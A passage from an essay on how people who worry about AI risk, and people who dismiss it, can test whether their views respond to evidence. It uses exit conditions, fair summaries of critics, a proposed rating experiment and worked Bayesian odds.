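Exit conditions are another sign. Rotblat could leave Los Alamos because he had joined for a reason that events could remove. *You have to let go sometimes* (2022), an overview of research on letting go of goals, suggests that a written condition may not be enough by itself. According to the overview, people take up new goals more easily if they have made "if this happens, I will do that" plans, but having alternative goals also matters, and close relationships can help or hinder. Keeping one serious interest and a few friends outside AI safety would therefore make a researcher's written condition more believable.

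Whether a person can listen to outside critics also matters. One check is whether they can explain a critic's view in a way the critic would accept, and name something they changed because of it. Reading hostile posts to feel superior doesn't count. An angry reply to an insult is weak evidence of distortion, because insults provoke people with good judgement too.

A researcher can pass one of these checks and fail another, for example by following every new result carefully but being unable to imagine leaving. Nobody seems to have measured any of this among people who work on AI risk. A simple experiment would be to ask worried and unworried people to rate the methods of a study of an AI system. Everyone would read the same methods, but half of each group would see alarming results and half would see reassuring ones. If worried people praise the methods only when the results are alarming,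 their concern is affecting their judgement.

### The same test for people who dismiss the risk

That experiment includes unworried people because they can fail in the same way. A person can be committed to the view that AI is harmless, or that only its present harms matter, and have a career, friendships and a reputation that depend on it. Someone who won't discuss extinction because they think it distracts from present harms is assuming an effect that Hoes and Gilardi looked for and did not consistently find.

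In Field's survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that catastrophe is impossible. Another wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" The second view may be correct, but anyone who holds it should be able to say what a system built with the current approach would have to do to prove them wrong. If they demand more each time a system meets their standard, they are like a worried forecaster who postpones the predicted date each time it passes.

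Someone whose estimate of the risk is extreme can respond perfectly to evidence and still look stubborn to outsiders, because the percentage barely changes. If someone at 99.99%, like Yampolskiy, learns something 100 times more likely in a world where AI is safe, the odds of doom should fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 100 to 1, which is still 99%. A sceptic at 0.01% who learns something 100 times more likely in a world where AI is dangerous should rise only to about 1%. If someone's estimate is literally zero, no evidence can raise it.
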